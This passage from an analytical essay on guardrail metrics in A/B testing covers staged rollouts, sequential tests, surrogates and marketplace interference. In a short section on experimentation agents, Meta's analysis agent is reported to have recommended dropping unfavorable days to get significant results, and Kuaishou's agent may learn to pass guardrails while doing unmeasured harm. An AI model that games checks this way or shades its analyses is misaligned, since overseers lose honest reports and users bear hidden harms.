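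Spotify hasn't published how the 42% splits between regressions and useless changes, but its post *Beyond Winning* narrows it down a little. It reports that in the two parts of the company that run about 80% of its experiments, roughly 12% of experiments produce a win and 64% produce a usable answer, meaning a win, a detected regression, or a neutral result from a test large enough to trust. Regressions and trustworthy neutral results therefore make up about 52%. If all of the 42% were regressions, only about 10% of experiments would have ended with a trustworthy neutral result. That is possible, but a more even split fits the numbers just as well, and the 42% may cover a different period from the other figures.

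False alarms probably explain little of it. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* mentions 1% as a common setting for the total false-alarm rate of its tests for worsening metrics and experiment quality. At that rate, no more than about one harmless experiment in a hundred should trigger a false alarm.

The remaining 36% of experiments were faulty, too small or cut short, and none of them detected a regression. They are more worrying for a safety claim because users received the changes, and Spotify can't tell from the results whether the changes made anything worse for them. But Spotify counts a neutral test as too small if even one of its metrics lacks enough data, so many of these tests were still informative about some guardrails.

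### Do guardrails block good changes?

Product teams object that guardrails stop improvements, and Spotify's simulation supports this objection. In it, a rule with five guardrails and no correction for false negatives rejected about three out of four good changes when the metrics were independent. Companies don't see this loss because they never learn what a rejected change would have done. Schultzberg and colleagues report that experimenters hesitate to add a guardrail that would require too large a sample, and may then consider the metric informally, without controlling the risk of error.

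A more radical version of the objection is that a company should give up fixed error rates and launch whatever has the best expected return. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) argues that this typically serves organizations better than standard significance tests. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), Netflix researchers estimated how much each of several launch rules would have added to the company's main metric over 123 past A/B tests, and the work led Netflix to adopt a new decision metric. A company could use the same method to estimate how much its guardrails reduce gains in its main metric.

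But that calculation would include harm to users only as far as the main metric captures it. *Optimizing Returns* itself warns that optimizing short-term metrics can have bad side effects for users, and it accepts that conservative thresholds can be optimal when losses weigh more heavily than gains. Losses usually do weigh more heavily for the users who bear them. If the platform wrongly rejects a good change, everyone keeps the product they already had and the team can run a bigger test, but if it launches a harmful one, some people are worse off until somebody notices.

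The objection is also weaker where a failed guardrail only leads to a review, as at Airbnb and Spotify, because a false alarm mostly just delays the launch. Review makes guardrails less of a burden on the company, but they protect users less reliably, because the reviewers can approve a real loss if they like what the company gets in return.

A company that wants to reject fewer good changes can run larger tests, drop guardrails that duplicate one another, or widen the margins. Only larger tests protect users as well as before. Doubling a margin cuts the number of users needed to a quarter, but it also doubles the largest loss that counts as harmless.

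## Raising exposure in stages and stopping in time

Larger tests make launch decisions safer, but they expose more people to a change before anyone knows whether it is harmful. Companies therefore often release a change in stages, for example to 1% of users, then 10%, then 50%, and stop if something goes wrong. If a change cuts revenue from the first 1% of users by 20%, the company loses 0.2% of its total revenue until someone stops it. If everyone had the change, one day would cost as much as 100 days at the 1% stage.

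Staging limits how many people a bad change reaches, but those people still experience its full harm. On a platform with 100 million users, a 1% stage exposes a million people.

Also, only large harms are detectable in small stages. Suppose a shop has a million users, 5% of them buy something on a given day, and each stage lasts one day and has a control group the same size as the exposed group.

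| Share of users exposed | Smallest drop in purchases that a 5% test catches 80% of the time | What that drop costs across all users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 15% | 0.15% |
| 10% | 4.9% | 0.49% |
| 50% | 2.2% | 1.1% |

A 20% drop would probably show up on the first day. A 3% drop has almost an even chance of going undetected through the 1% and 10% stages, after which the change that caused it reaches half of all users. Rare harms, such as the signs of psychosis among ChatGPT users, are even harder to detect.

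*Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) sets the size of each stage with a budget, much as a conservative bandit does. The company decides how much it is willing to lose on the whole release, and the method calculates how many new users each stage can include while keeping the probability of using up that budget below a chosen limit. Caution has a downside here too, because slow releases delay good features, and the delays add up at a company that releases thousands of features a year.

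### Why daily checks cause false alarms

A staged release works only if someone keeps checking the results, but ordinary tests don't allow for repeated checks. A 5% test raises a false alarm 5% of the time if the team looks once, at the planned end. The estimate drifts by chance as data come in, so a team that keeps checking and stops at the first significant result will raise false alarms more often than that.

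Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, simulated a 14-day A/B test in which checking the data daily raised the rate of false launches to 17%. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports a simulation in which 100 checks produced false positives 37.6% of the time. With unlimited data, the false positive rate can reach 100%, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015).

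How repeated checks affect users depends on the test. With a test that looks for harm, repeated checks mainly stop more harmless changes, which annoys product teams and may lead them to ignore alarms. With a non-inferiority test, repeated checks let more harmful changes through. If a change lowers a guardrail metric by the full margin, a single check passes it 5% of the time, but a team that checks daily for two weeks and launches at the first pass will launch it almost 20% of the time.

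### An interval that holds at every moment

A confidence sequence solves this problem. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. Mathis and Waudby-Smith explain in *Confidence Horizons* (2026) that a 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, however long the test runs. The team can therefore check the results whenever it likes and stop for any reason.

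Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, describe the version that Adobe offers its customers. Slightly simplified, the interval after $n$ users is

$$\bar d_n \pm \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(n\rho^2+1)}{n^2\rho^2}\,\ln\frac{\sqrt{n\rho^2+1}}{\delta}},$$

where $\bar d_n$ is the estimated difference between the groups, $\sigma$ measures the noise per user, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. The company fixes $\rho$ in advance to choose the sample size at which the interval works best. The guarantee is approximate and needs a reasonably large sample.

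Suppose 20,000 users are split evenly between an old page, where 5.0% buy something, and a new one, where 4.2% do. The observed drop is 0.8 percentage points. With $\sigma = 0.44$, an ordinary 95% interval extends 0.6 points either side of that estimate, so it excludes zero. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\rho = 0.02$, the confidence sequence extends 0.94 points, so it runs from a drop of 1.74 points to a rise of 0.14. A team that planned to check the results only once, at 20,000 users, could use the ordinary interval and conclude that the new page lowers the purchase rate, but a team that has been checking throughout needs the wider one and has to wait. At 40,000 users, the sequence extends 0.67 points, and the same observed drop would be enough to stop.

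Maharaj and colleagues estimate that this flexibility requires two to three times as many users to have the same chance of detecting an effect. The test can still end early if the harm is much larger than expected. In 2,089 real tests on Adobe's platform, 15% were significant by the ordinary test but not by the confidence sequence. Some of those were probably false alarms and others real effects that needed more data, but the comparison can't show which were which.

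Part of the extra width comes from keeping the intervals valid indefinitely, which most companies don't need because no A/B test runs forever. Mathis and Waudby-Smith construct narrower intervals that stay valid only up to a fixed end point. These are better suited to a two-week guardrail test.

### Automatic shutdown at Airbnb and Netflix

*How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*, by Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues, describes Safe Deploys, a system that automatically raises exposure and stops bad experiments. It usually moves from stage to stage on a timer, receives new data about every five minutes, and uses sequential tests so that it can check repeatedly. During the first 24 hours, it shuts an experiment down immediately if a metric drops by more than 20% with an adjusted p-value of 0.01 or less. After that, Airbnb relies on slower but more complete results.

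With its 20% threshold, Safe Deploys mainly catches severe harms. A change that cuts bookings by 15% would normally stay live and reach more users at each stage. The system still improves on the earlier practice, when nearly a quarter of Airbnb's teams raised exposure by hand and checked the metrics themselves, often missing harms that were significant but not obvious. A year after Airbnb turned the system on by default, more than 85% of experiment starts had used it. Lin and colleagues credit it with helping to prevent dozens of incidents, but they don't report how many harmless experiments it shut down.

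Netflix uses sequential tests to catch faulty software releases. In a canary test, a small random group gets the new version and a control group gets a copy of the old one. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) compares the whole distribution of a metric in the two groups instead of the average. This matters because a release can leave the average wait for a film unchanged while lengthening the longest waits, which mostly affect people whose connections are already slow.

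In one release, the sequential test detected longer waits after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped films from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11.08 seconds. Netflix's older tests would have taken 30 minutes or more. The sequential test also raised no false alarms in 100 simulated runs with no difference between the groups, while two ordinary tests repeated after every observation raised 64 and 57. But these two releases are favorable cases, because Netflix has enormous traffic and both faults appeared as soon as someone pressed play. Lindon and colleagues note that problems on rarely used devices take longer to detect.

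If the test finds no fault, it ends once it has shown that the two distributions differ by less than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 1% and a 1% chance of error, the test's formula implies that this can take about 1.5 million plays in each group. Even then, up to 1% of plays could have changed from starting normally to starting after a very long delay.

Fast shutdown also requires a metric that gets worse, so neither system would have stopped the GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in 2025.

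### Agents that propose and judge experiments

Kuaishou has given much of its experimental process to software agents. Its AgentX system, described in June 2026, proposes changes to the recommender, writes the code, runs the live tests and evaluates the results. In three weeks it tested 100 changes live, and each AI worker ran about 12 experiments at a time, compared with 1.5 for an engineer.

In *AgentX*, the agent can change only parameters on an approved list, and each new configuration must spend a minimum time on a small share of traffic before it receives more. Guardrails can block a change or send it to people for review, while other metrics are only monitored. A change with a large enough gain can pass the review despite moderate damage.

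Most guardrails feed into a combined score that weighs several business objectives against each other, so one falling metric doesn't block a change by itself. This reduces false alarms, but it has the same weakness as a floor under total revenue, where a gain in one place offsets a loss in another. The agent can also extend a test after seeing its results, which is another form of repeated checking. The paper doesn't mention a correction for this when it describes how the agent judges tests.

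In August 2026, Kuaishou engineers and academic colleagues described A/B Agent, which tunes shopping recommendations. It tried five strategies in eight days, each on 10% of traffic, whereas human experts had spent 14 days on theirs. Human reviewers could block a strategy that put the system at risk, but they didn't judge the strategy's benefits.

| Strategy | Sales | Watch time | Live-stream sales | Platform sales | Platform orders |
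| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent, 1 | +1.123% | −0.067% | −1.245% | −0.355% | +0.048% |
| Agent, 2 | +2.566% | −0.033% | −1.136% | −0.115% | −0.086% |
| Agent, 3 | +2.902% | +0.085% | −0.108% | +0.639% | +0.176% |
| Agent, 4 | +3.253% | +0.022% | +0.294% | +0.314% | +0.033% |
| Agent, 5 | +4.829% | +0.078% | +0.812% | +0.188% | +0.288% |
| Experts | +2.679% | −0.093% | −0.636% | +0.399% | +0.026% |

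The last four columns are the guardrails. The final strategy did better than the experts' on three of them and worse on platform sales, by 0.211 percentage points. All 24 confidence intervals for the guardrails include zero, so that difference is well within the noise, as is nearly everything else in those columns. *A/B Agent* reports gains on every guardrail, but the interval for platform sales under the final strategy runs from a 0.38% fall to a 0.76% rise, so the strategy would have failed a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.3%.

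The agent's own scoring is also lenient when the data is weak. It shrinks each metric's change according to how uncertain that change is, then adds the gains in its main metrics and subtracts a penalty for each guardrail that fell. A measured fall in a noisy guardrail therefore lowers the score less than an equal fall in a precise one, although the true loss in the noisy one could be larger.

### What happens to a guardrail after many attempts

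A guardrail is an independent check when the people who designed a change weren't trying to satisfy it. A/B Agent was trying to satisfy the guardrail, and it received four rounds of feedback before its final strategy. Such a search produces some passes by chance, as testing repeated versions of a neutral launch does. If 20 harmful versions each independently have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

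Stricter tests on new data can control this. Sun and colleagues studied AI analysts that keep revising their own decision rules. Their method freezes each new version, tests it on newly simulated data, and allows a smaller chance of error with each attempt. In the A/B testing example, the rate of false launches stayed at or below 4.4%, compared with up to 18.3% when updates went unchecked. A platform could apply the same method to its guardrails. With a total allowance of 5%, the first version would get a 3% chance of a wrong pass and the tenth only 0.03%. The tenth test would need about three times as many users as an ordinary 5% test.

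New data don't help with harms that no guardrail measures. Sun and colleagues also tried checking every version against one fixed set of simulated cases. This worked in the A/B testing example, but in an example about drug trials, versions with too many errors passed in 20% of runs because they failed in situations that the fixed set didn't include. An agent that learns from its guardrails may likewise favor changes that do harm the guardrails don't measure. A/B Agent's results hint at this, though the pattern could be chance. Between the third strategy and the fifth, the gain in sales grew from 2.9% to 4.8%, while the gain in orders in the part of the app under test, which wasn't a guardrail, shrank from 2.7% to 1.1%.

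People can push an agent in the same direction. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a number of sessions, the agent that helps Meta's staff analyze experiments recommended tricks such as leaving out unfavorable days. Some users had asked it to find any seven-day period with a significant result. Meta now audits sessions for such searches, and its agent doesn't make launch decisions. *AutoLR* (2026) describes a system that develops changes to a recommender by itself, but engineers still choose which changes to test on users, and people approve every full launch.

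Human approval is not much of an independent check if the reviewers see only the metrics the agent has already optimized. A company could keep a few measures of harm, such as complaints or results for small groups of users, out of the agent's objective and memory, and use them to decide whether to block a launch. The agent could still learn something about the hidden measures from each blocked launch, so the company would have to replace them from time to time.

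## What a short test on some users misses about a permanent launch

Even a measure of harm that no agent has optimized covers only the weeks of the test and the people in it. A launched change reaches everyone and may stay in place for years. The company therefore has to guess how the effect will develop over time, and how it will differ once every user has the change. Sigerson and colleagues describe the usual form of the first guess, in which engineers have seven days of clicks, likes and return visits from an A/B test of a ranking change and want to predict how many people will use the platform each day six months later.

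### How often an effect changes sign

The worst mistake would be to launch a change that looks good in the test but later proves harmful. Most of the experts at the workshop thought such reversals were rare, and that published research makes them look more common than they are because reversals are interesting. Netflix researchers reviewed 200 A/B tests and found that the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of them. Microsoft researchers wrote in 2012 that they couldn't find one experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

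The Netflix figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If Netflix's win rate is close to Spotify's 12%, a rule of never launching anything would agree with the two-month decision about 88% of the time. The share of launches that were mistakes also depends on which tests the ten disagreements came from. If 24 of the 200 changes passed at two weeks and all ten disagreements were among them, 10 of the 24 launches, or 42%, would have been mistakes.

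Microsoft's finding doesn't cover the most important case for a guardrail, in which the test detects nothing and the harm appears later. This can easily happen with daily use, because people take time to form or drop a habit. When a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily active users has a half-life of around a month, meaning it takes about that long to reach half its final size. If the effect grows along a smooth curve, a test shows 15% of it after one week, 28% after two weeks and 75% after two months. A change that eventually reduces daily users by 1.8% would show a drop of only 0.5% at two weeks, and could pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1%.

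Some effects develop even more slowly. In a 21-month experiment, the music service Pandora varied how many ads listeners heard, and effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. If these effects followed the same kind of curve, their half-life would be about two months or longer. Other effects shrink. When Pinterest tested badges, the small markers on an app's icon that signal something new, daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later fell to 2.5%. A short test would have overestimated the later gain by a factor of almost three.

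### The known reversals

Sigerson and colleagues say reversals are more common with changes to content quality, games that push players hard to spend money, and price tests. The results of Airbnb's pricing tests can reverse because the best price for a night depends on how far ahead guests book it, and a short test covers only part of the booking period. Most of the documented cases, though, involve quality.

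Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms, the parts of the ranking formula that push down low-quality posts. The most important terms were those against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show ads. After a month, the group was more active by most measures, and its users saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, it was less active than everyone else. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, trace the first result to an internal Facebook document from 2019 and the second to a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. They give no figure for the later decline. If Facebook kept adding quality terms for everyone else during those two years, the two feeds also grew further apart, which could explain part of the decline.

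The YouTube case also has two sources. In a 2021 blog post, YouTube engineer Cristos Goodrow wrote that demoting salacious and tabloid-style videos had raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. He didn't mention an earlier fall. But a 2017 book by the investor John Doerr quotes Goodrow on what seems to be the same change, and in that account watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, then had recovered and grown by the three-month mark. So the evidence for the reversal is one YouTube executive's account, with no margin of error for either number.

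The best-documented case is an experiment on Bing. Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, deliberately made search results worse for a treatment group and tracked its behavior during and after the experiment. At first, people reworded their queries more often to finish the same task. Then they gradually lost confidence in the search engine and came back less often. A company that treated the number of queries as a sign of engagement would have counted the worse results as an improvement.

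Meta found that when Facebook began sending people only the notifications most relevant to them, time spent on Facebook fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year.

An engagement guardrail would have led to the wrong decision in several of these cases. A floor on watch time would have counted against YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos at three weeks, and a floor on activity would have cleared the removal of Facebook's quality terms at one month. Reversals seem to be much more common among changes to how much clickbait people see than among experiments overall, and those are the changes for which someone would want a guardrail to protect users. Reversals may well be rare overall, since most experiments change things like button colors or loading times.

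The usual explanation is that low-quality content attracts attention now and drives people away later. Many participants in an earlier workshop, on which the paper by Cunningham and colleagues is based, had found that content with higher predicted engagement tends to have lower quality scores. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they later say they don't like those posts. YouTube disagrees with Zuckerberg. Goodrow reported no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average, and noted that flat-earth videos get far fewer views than other videos about the Earth.

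The disagreement is hard to settle with a platform's own logs. A post with a poor quality score gets into the feed only if the system predicts that it will be unusually engaging. Among the posts that people see, low-quality ones will therefore look engaging even if low-quality posts in general are not. An average over all flat-earth videos avoids this problem but includes thousands that nobody would have watched, while a ranking system promotes the few that do well.

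### Predicting the long run

Few companies can wait two years for every decision, so they use surrogates, which are short-term measurements that predict a long-term effect. The simplest surrogate is an early measurement of the same metric, such as daily users in the first week to predict daily users in six months. Sigerson and colleagues report that this is often hard to improve on. It works badly for rare events such as travel bookings, for new products, and for revenue when a company can raise it now in ways that reduce engagement.

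A more elaborate surrogate combines several measurements. In a linear version, the predicted long-term effect is

$$\hat\tau_{\text{long}} = b_1\hat\tau_1 + b_2\hat\tau_2 + \dots + b_k\hat\tau_k,$$

where $\hat\tau_j$ is the change's measured effect on short-term metric $j$, and $b_j$ is the amount by which the long-term outcome moves when that metric moves by one unit. The difficulty lies in finding the weights. Most companies have to estimate them from ordinary user records, and three conditions must then hold.

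- Nothing unmeasured drives both the short-term metrics and the long-term outcome. People with more free time visit more often this week and also six months from now, so the records make an extra visit look more valuable than it is.
- The change affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term metrics. If a new feed gradually erodes people's trust without changing their clicks or visits, the surrogate predicts no effect.
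- The relationship in the old data still holds for the new change and the people who will get it.

A permanent launch breaks the second condition almost by definition, because the change keeps acting on users after the short-term measurements end. Many of the experts also doubted the first condition. Pandora's researchers could check it by comparing 21 months of experimental results with estimates from ordinary records. A range of methods for correcting such records often gave biased estimates, some with the wrong sign.

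A biased surrogate can still lead to good launch decisions. Two companies at the workshop reported that their surrogates agreed closely with long-term results. But a guardrail depends on the size of an effect as well as its sign. If a surrogate halves every effect, a guardrail with a 1% margin would allow long-term losses of almost 2%.

The confidence interval doesn't reflect this, because it usually covers only chance error. A worse surrogate can even have a narrower interval. If the short-term metrics explain a share $R^2$ of the differences between users in the long-term outcome, the interval around the predicted effect is only about $\sqrt{R^2}$ times as wide as the interval from measuring that outcome directly. For example, if direct measurement has a standard error of 0.5% and the metrics explain 10% of the variation, the surrogate's standard error is about 0.16%. Suppose both methods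 estimate a drop of 0.1%. In a non-inferiority test with a 0.5% margin, the surrogate passes because its lower limit is a drop of 0.36%, while direct measurement fails because its lower limit is a drop of 0.92%. If the metrics explained only 4% of the variation, the surrogate's interval would be even narrower.

Companies with many long experiments can instead learn the weights by comparing short-term and long-term effects across past tests. Sigerson and colleagues recommend this where possible, but the comparison can be misleading. If one treatment group happens to contain more heavy users, both its short-term and long-term numbers will be high. Analysts would then find a strong relationship between the two even in sham experiments that changed nothing. One remedy is to split each experiment's users randomly in half and take the short-term effect from one half and the long-term effect from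 the other.

Even a well-estimated surrogate can stop working once a team tries to raise it. One workshop participant described a company that finds that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60. If a team then sent everyone a notification every seven days, day-7 engagement would rise. But the original correlation came from people who returned because they liked the product, so there is little reason to expect the same rise on day 60. For similar reasons, a surrogate that works for notification experiments can be badly wrong for ranking experiments.

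### Long-running holdout groups

A company has to run at least some long experiments to check a surrogate. Many keep a holdout group, a random set of users who don't get new features, often for six to twelve months. Comparing this group with other users also helps reveal the slow decline that a series of small losses can cause, because it measures the combined effect of everything the company launched in the meantime.

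Several platforms have kept some users on a mostly chronological feed as a holdout from ranking. Twitter's group, which began in 2016, saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Facebook tried a similar feed in 2018, and time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. In a 2020 experiment, time spent over three months was on average 20% lower on Facebook and 10% lower on Instagram.

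These results show how long engagement can take to settle, but not whether the people in those groups were better or worse off. Someone who spends 20% less time on Facebook may be glad of it. But the chronological feed in the 2020 experiment raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, because it lacked the quality terms in the normal ranking.

The long-term outcomes in this literature are nearly all business outcomes such as daily users, time spent and revenue. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. But ranking changes can affect how often people report specific experiences, such as harassment. A company that wants a long-term guardrail for users would therefore probably learn more by asking people whether anyone harassed them last week than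 by asking how satisfied they are with life.

Companies also have few long-term results for changes that looked bad early on, because teams stop clearly harmful experiments and companies reserve long holdouts for their most important features. This selection matters for safety because when a surrogate predicts a loss, the company has to assume that the surrogate works as well for losses as for gains, and it has little data to check that assumption.

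Short tests also include too many heavy users. Someone who opens an app every day is certain to appear in a one-week test, while someone who opens it once a month has about a 23% chance. If the platform has equal numbers of both, the daily users make up 81% of the test. People who quit because of an earlier change aren't in it.

Long holdouts raise an ethical problem when the withheld feature protects people. Facebook's group with fewer quality terms saw more clickbait for two years. Meta limits holdouts much more strictly for posts that violate its policies. According to its *Integrity holdouts*, updated in March 2026, Meta leaves a small subset of these posts up to measure how well enforcement works, but removes or restricts each one within seven days and never delays action on severe violations such as images of child exploitation. The seven-day limit reduces the harm from any one post,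 but it would also make an effect that takes two years to appear much harder to find.

### When users compete for the same things

The chronological-feed experiments measured only the people who saw the different feed, not the people who wrote the posts or the friends who read the replies. A/B tests generally have this gap because they assume there is no interference, meaning that one user's treatment doesn't change another user's outcome.

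Suppose a travel site has 100 cabins for a holiday weekend and 200 people who each want one. Normally half of them get one. The site tests a faster booking button on 100 of these people, who get 60 of the cabins, while the 100 people with the old button get 40. In the test, the new button appears to increase bookings by 50%. When the site launches the button for everyone, it still has only 100 cabins, so bookings don't increase.

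The test also hurt the control group. Ten people in it who would normally have found cabins didn't get them, because users with the faster button took them first. A guardrail that compares the two groups can't reveal this harm, because the control group is its baseline.

Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, use a simple model of this problem:

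$$Y_i = \alpha_i + \beta Z_i + \gamma\rho_i + \text{noise}.$$

In their model, $Y_i$ is a seller's result, but the same model works equally well for buyers. $Z_i$ is 1 if person $i$ has the change and 0 if not, and $\rho_i$ is the share of that person's competitors who have it. In an ordinary A/B test, both groups face about the same share of treated competitors, so the difference between their results is $\beta$. A full launch moves both $Z$ and $\rho$ from 0 to 1, so its effect is $\beta+\gamma$. In the cabin example, $\beta$ is 0.2 and $\gamma$ is −0.2, so a full launch has no effect.

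In a marketplace, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ usually have opposite signs, so the test exaggerates both gains and losses. On a social network they often have the same sign, so the test understates the effect. Understating the effect is the more dangerous error for a guardrail. Suppose a new feature makes it easier to send abusive messages to strangers. The strangers receive as much abuse whether or not they have the feature, so $\beta$ is zero and all of the harm is in $\gamma$. The test will show no difference in abuse received between the two groups, however many people take part.

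### Measuring the bias at Airbnb

Holtz and colleagues measured interference on Airbnb in March 2019 by running two versions of the same experiment. For six days, the company charged guests higher fees on some of 2.6 million listings and lower fees on the rest. The researchers first grouped listings that guests tended to view in the same search into clusters of up to 1,000. In a quarter of the clusters, they assigned fees to each listing at random, as an ordinary A/B test would. In the other three quarters, they gave every listing in a cluster the same fee level.

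Higher fees reduced bookings by 0.345 per listing in the ordinary version and by 0.277 in the clustered version. Interference therefore accounted for about 20% of the ordinary estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 29%. In the ordinary version, a guest who saw a high fee on one home could often switch to a similar home with a low fee. After a platform-wide fee increase, guests wouldn't have that cheaper alternative. Hosts' reactions to each other probably contributed little to the interference, because only 21% of hosts had looked at another listing in their own area in the previous month.

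The true bias is probably larger than 20%, because guests could still compare homes from different clusters. Two earlier studies of online marketplaces reported that simple experiments could overstate effects by up to 100%. In Airbnb's case, the bias would have made a bookings guardrail too strict. With a non-inferiority margin of 0.3 bookings per listing, the fee increase would have failed in the ordinary test and narrowly passed in the clustered one. For a change that attracts guests to the treated listings, the same bias would exaggerate the benefit and could make a loss for the whole market look like a gain.

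Clustering makes an experiment less precise. The standard errors in the paper imply that the clustered version needed about two and a half times as many listings to match the ordinary one. Another option is a switchback experiment, in which the whole market alternates between the old and new versions from one period to the next. This suits markets that clear quickly, such as ride-hailing, better than Airbnb, where guests often return over days or weeks before they book and may see both versions.

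### Subtracting an allowance for bias

A company that knows its estimate is biased can also require a margin for the bias before it approves a change. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference*, from October 2026, does this for a ride-hailing company that pays drivers extra to work in certain zones of a city. The payments attract drivers from neighboring zones, so the plan that produces the most trips overall may leave fewer drivers where people already wait longest. The guardrail covers the 46 zones with the longest waits, out of 232, and limits how many trips they may lose in total.

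The method, ESGuard, starts from records of earlier half-hour slots in which the company paid the bonus in randomly chosen zones. It assumes that the number of trips in a zone depends on whether that zone has the bonus and on what share of its neighbors do.

1. It splits the records in half and uses the first half to draw up 8 to 16 candidate plans.
2. In the second half, it looks for slots in which each guarded zone had the same conditions as it would under the plan. Often there are none. Exact matches exist for all the necessary zones in only 17–19% of plans, so the method pools slots with similar conditions and fits a straight line through them.
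3. It calculates how wrong the straight line could be if the true relationship is curved. This is the bias allowance.
4. It accepts a plan only if

$$\tilde G - \beta - c\,\hat v \;\ge\; -s,$$

where $\tilde G$ is the estimated change in trips in the guarded zones, $\beta$ is now the bias allowance, $c\,\hat v$ is an allowance for chance, and $s$ is the largest acceptable loss. Among the plans that pass, it picks the one with the largest estimated gain in total trips. If none passes with a positive gain, it abstains, and the company keeps its current system.

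The guarded zones together have 3,279 trips per slot, so a 1% tolerance allows a loss of 33 trips. Suppose a plan has an estimated loss of 5 trips, a chance allowance of 18 and a bias allowance of 12. ESGuard would reject it because the total of 35 exceeds 33, while a test that ignores bias would count only 23 and accept it. The chance allowance is large enough to hold for all the candidate plans at once, because the plan with the best estimate often ranks first by chance.

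The researchers tested ESGuard in a simulation based on 3.1 million real trips in New York. The demand and the map were real, but the researchers chose the effects of the bonus. The table gives the results with six months of simulated data, in the scenario where only the long-wait zones lose trips to their neighbors.

| What a plan must satisfy | Chosen plans that broke the guardrail | Runs that kept the current system | Average gain in trips per slot |
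| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate within the tolerance | 16% | 2% | 307 |
| The same after the chance allowance | 0.7% | 23% | 214 |
| The same after both allowances (ESGuard) | 0.06% (2 of 3,571) | 26% | 176 |

Most of the improvement comes from the allowance for chance. The bias allowance removes nearly all the remaining violations but reduces the average gain by 18%. The bias allowance matters more when the estimate is cruder. When the researchers averaged the pooled slots instead of fitting a line, it reduced the share of chosen plans that broke the guardrail from about 7% to zero.

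Because ESGuard is cautious, it often abstains when data are scarce. It abstained in 76% of runs with one month of data, 51% with three months, and 4% with two years. But few companies would want to pay random bonuses for two years before choosing a plan.

The guarantee also requires a limit on how curved the true relationship can be, which a real company wouldn't know. ESGuard estimates this limit from the first half of the data. In the simulation, the estimate was high enough for only 48% of the guarded zones. The method still rarely broke the guardrail, partly because its errors mostly made plans look worse than they were. The researchers point out that the errors won't always be in that direction.

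A much bigger problem arises if the company is wrong about who affects whom. ESGuard assumes that only neighboring zones affect each other. When the simulated losses instead followed actual travel routes, which link distant parts of the city, 56% of the chosen plans broke the guardrail. An optional check for missing connections reduced this to 40%. Giving ESGuard the routes as input made its estimates so uncertain that it abstained 98% of the time.

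More data doesn't fix this kind of mistake and can make it worse. In some of the simulations with missing connections, violations became more common as the records grew, because the allowance for chance shrank while the error from the wrong map stayed the same. A company with years of data could be very confident in a plan that takes drivers away from the people who already wait longest.

ESGuard also measures only what happens in the same half-hour as the bonus. Drivers who learn that a zone pays more may change where they work over the following weeks. In real ride-hailing markets, the number of drivers can take about two months to adjust to a change in pay. A plan can therefore pass the guardrail in every half-hour of the experiment and still leave the guarded zones short of drivers once the bonus is permanent.

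## What a safety certificate over user behaviour would have to show

Engineers who design control software for vehicles and machines have a standard way to deal with actions that pass every check now but cause harm later. A car moving at 20 meters per second that can brake at 5 meters per second squared needs 40 meters to stop. If it is 30 meters from a wall, it hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash.

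*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) therefore ties safety to sets of states. A set is safe if, from any state in it, a controller can always keep the system inside it. For the car, the safe set contains every speed $v$ and distance $d$ with $d \ge v^2/2a$, where $a$ is the braking deceleration. Braking from any of these states keeps the car in the set. If the set contains no collisions, checking at each step that the next state is also in the set is enough to rule them out forever.

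A controller with recursive feasibility never runs out of acceptable actions, because having one now guarantees having one at the next step. Planning ahead doesn't guarantee this. *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021) proposes a controller that plans ahead, but leaves the conditions for recursive feasibility to future research. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) proves the property for a design in which every plan must end in a set of states where a known backup controller can keep the system indefinitely. The learning system can then take any action that keeps a route to that set open.

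### The budget has a safe set

A conservative bandit's budget constraint is recursively feasible. The safe set contains every budget of zero or more, and the baseline is a backup that works from any budget in that set, because playing it always adds to the budget. So Zonlex can spend its budget down to zero and still have a safe move.

The proof is sound, but it protects only the company's surplus of clicks. This single number is the proof's entire state, and it contains no information about the condition of the people who clicked. The proof also requires the old page to keep performing as well as before, however the company has treated its users in the meantime.

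### A growing budget and a failing fallback

Suppose all of Zonlex's users trust the site at first. The old page gets 0.5 clicks per user per period, and a new page with misleading headlines gets 0.6. Users who have lost trust click less, at a rate of 0.3 on the old page and 0.36 on the new one. In each period the new page is shown, 5% of the users who still trust the site lose that trust, and nobody regains it. With a tolerance of 10%, the floor is 0.45 clicks per user per period.

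After $n$ periods with the new page, the share of users who trust the site is $0.95^n$ and the budget per user is

$$B_n = 4.8\,(1 - 0.95^n) - 0.09\,n.$$

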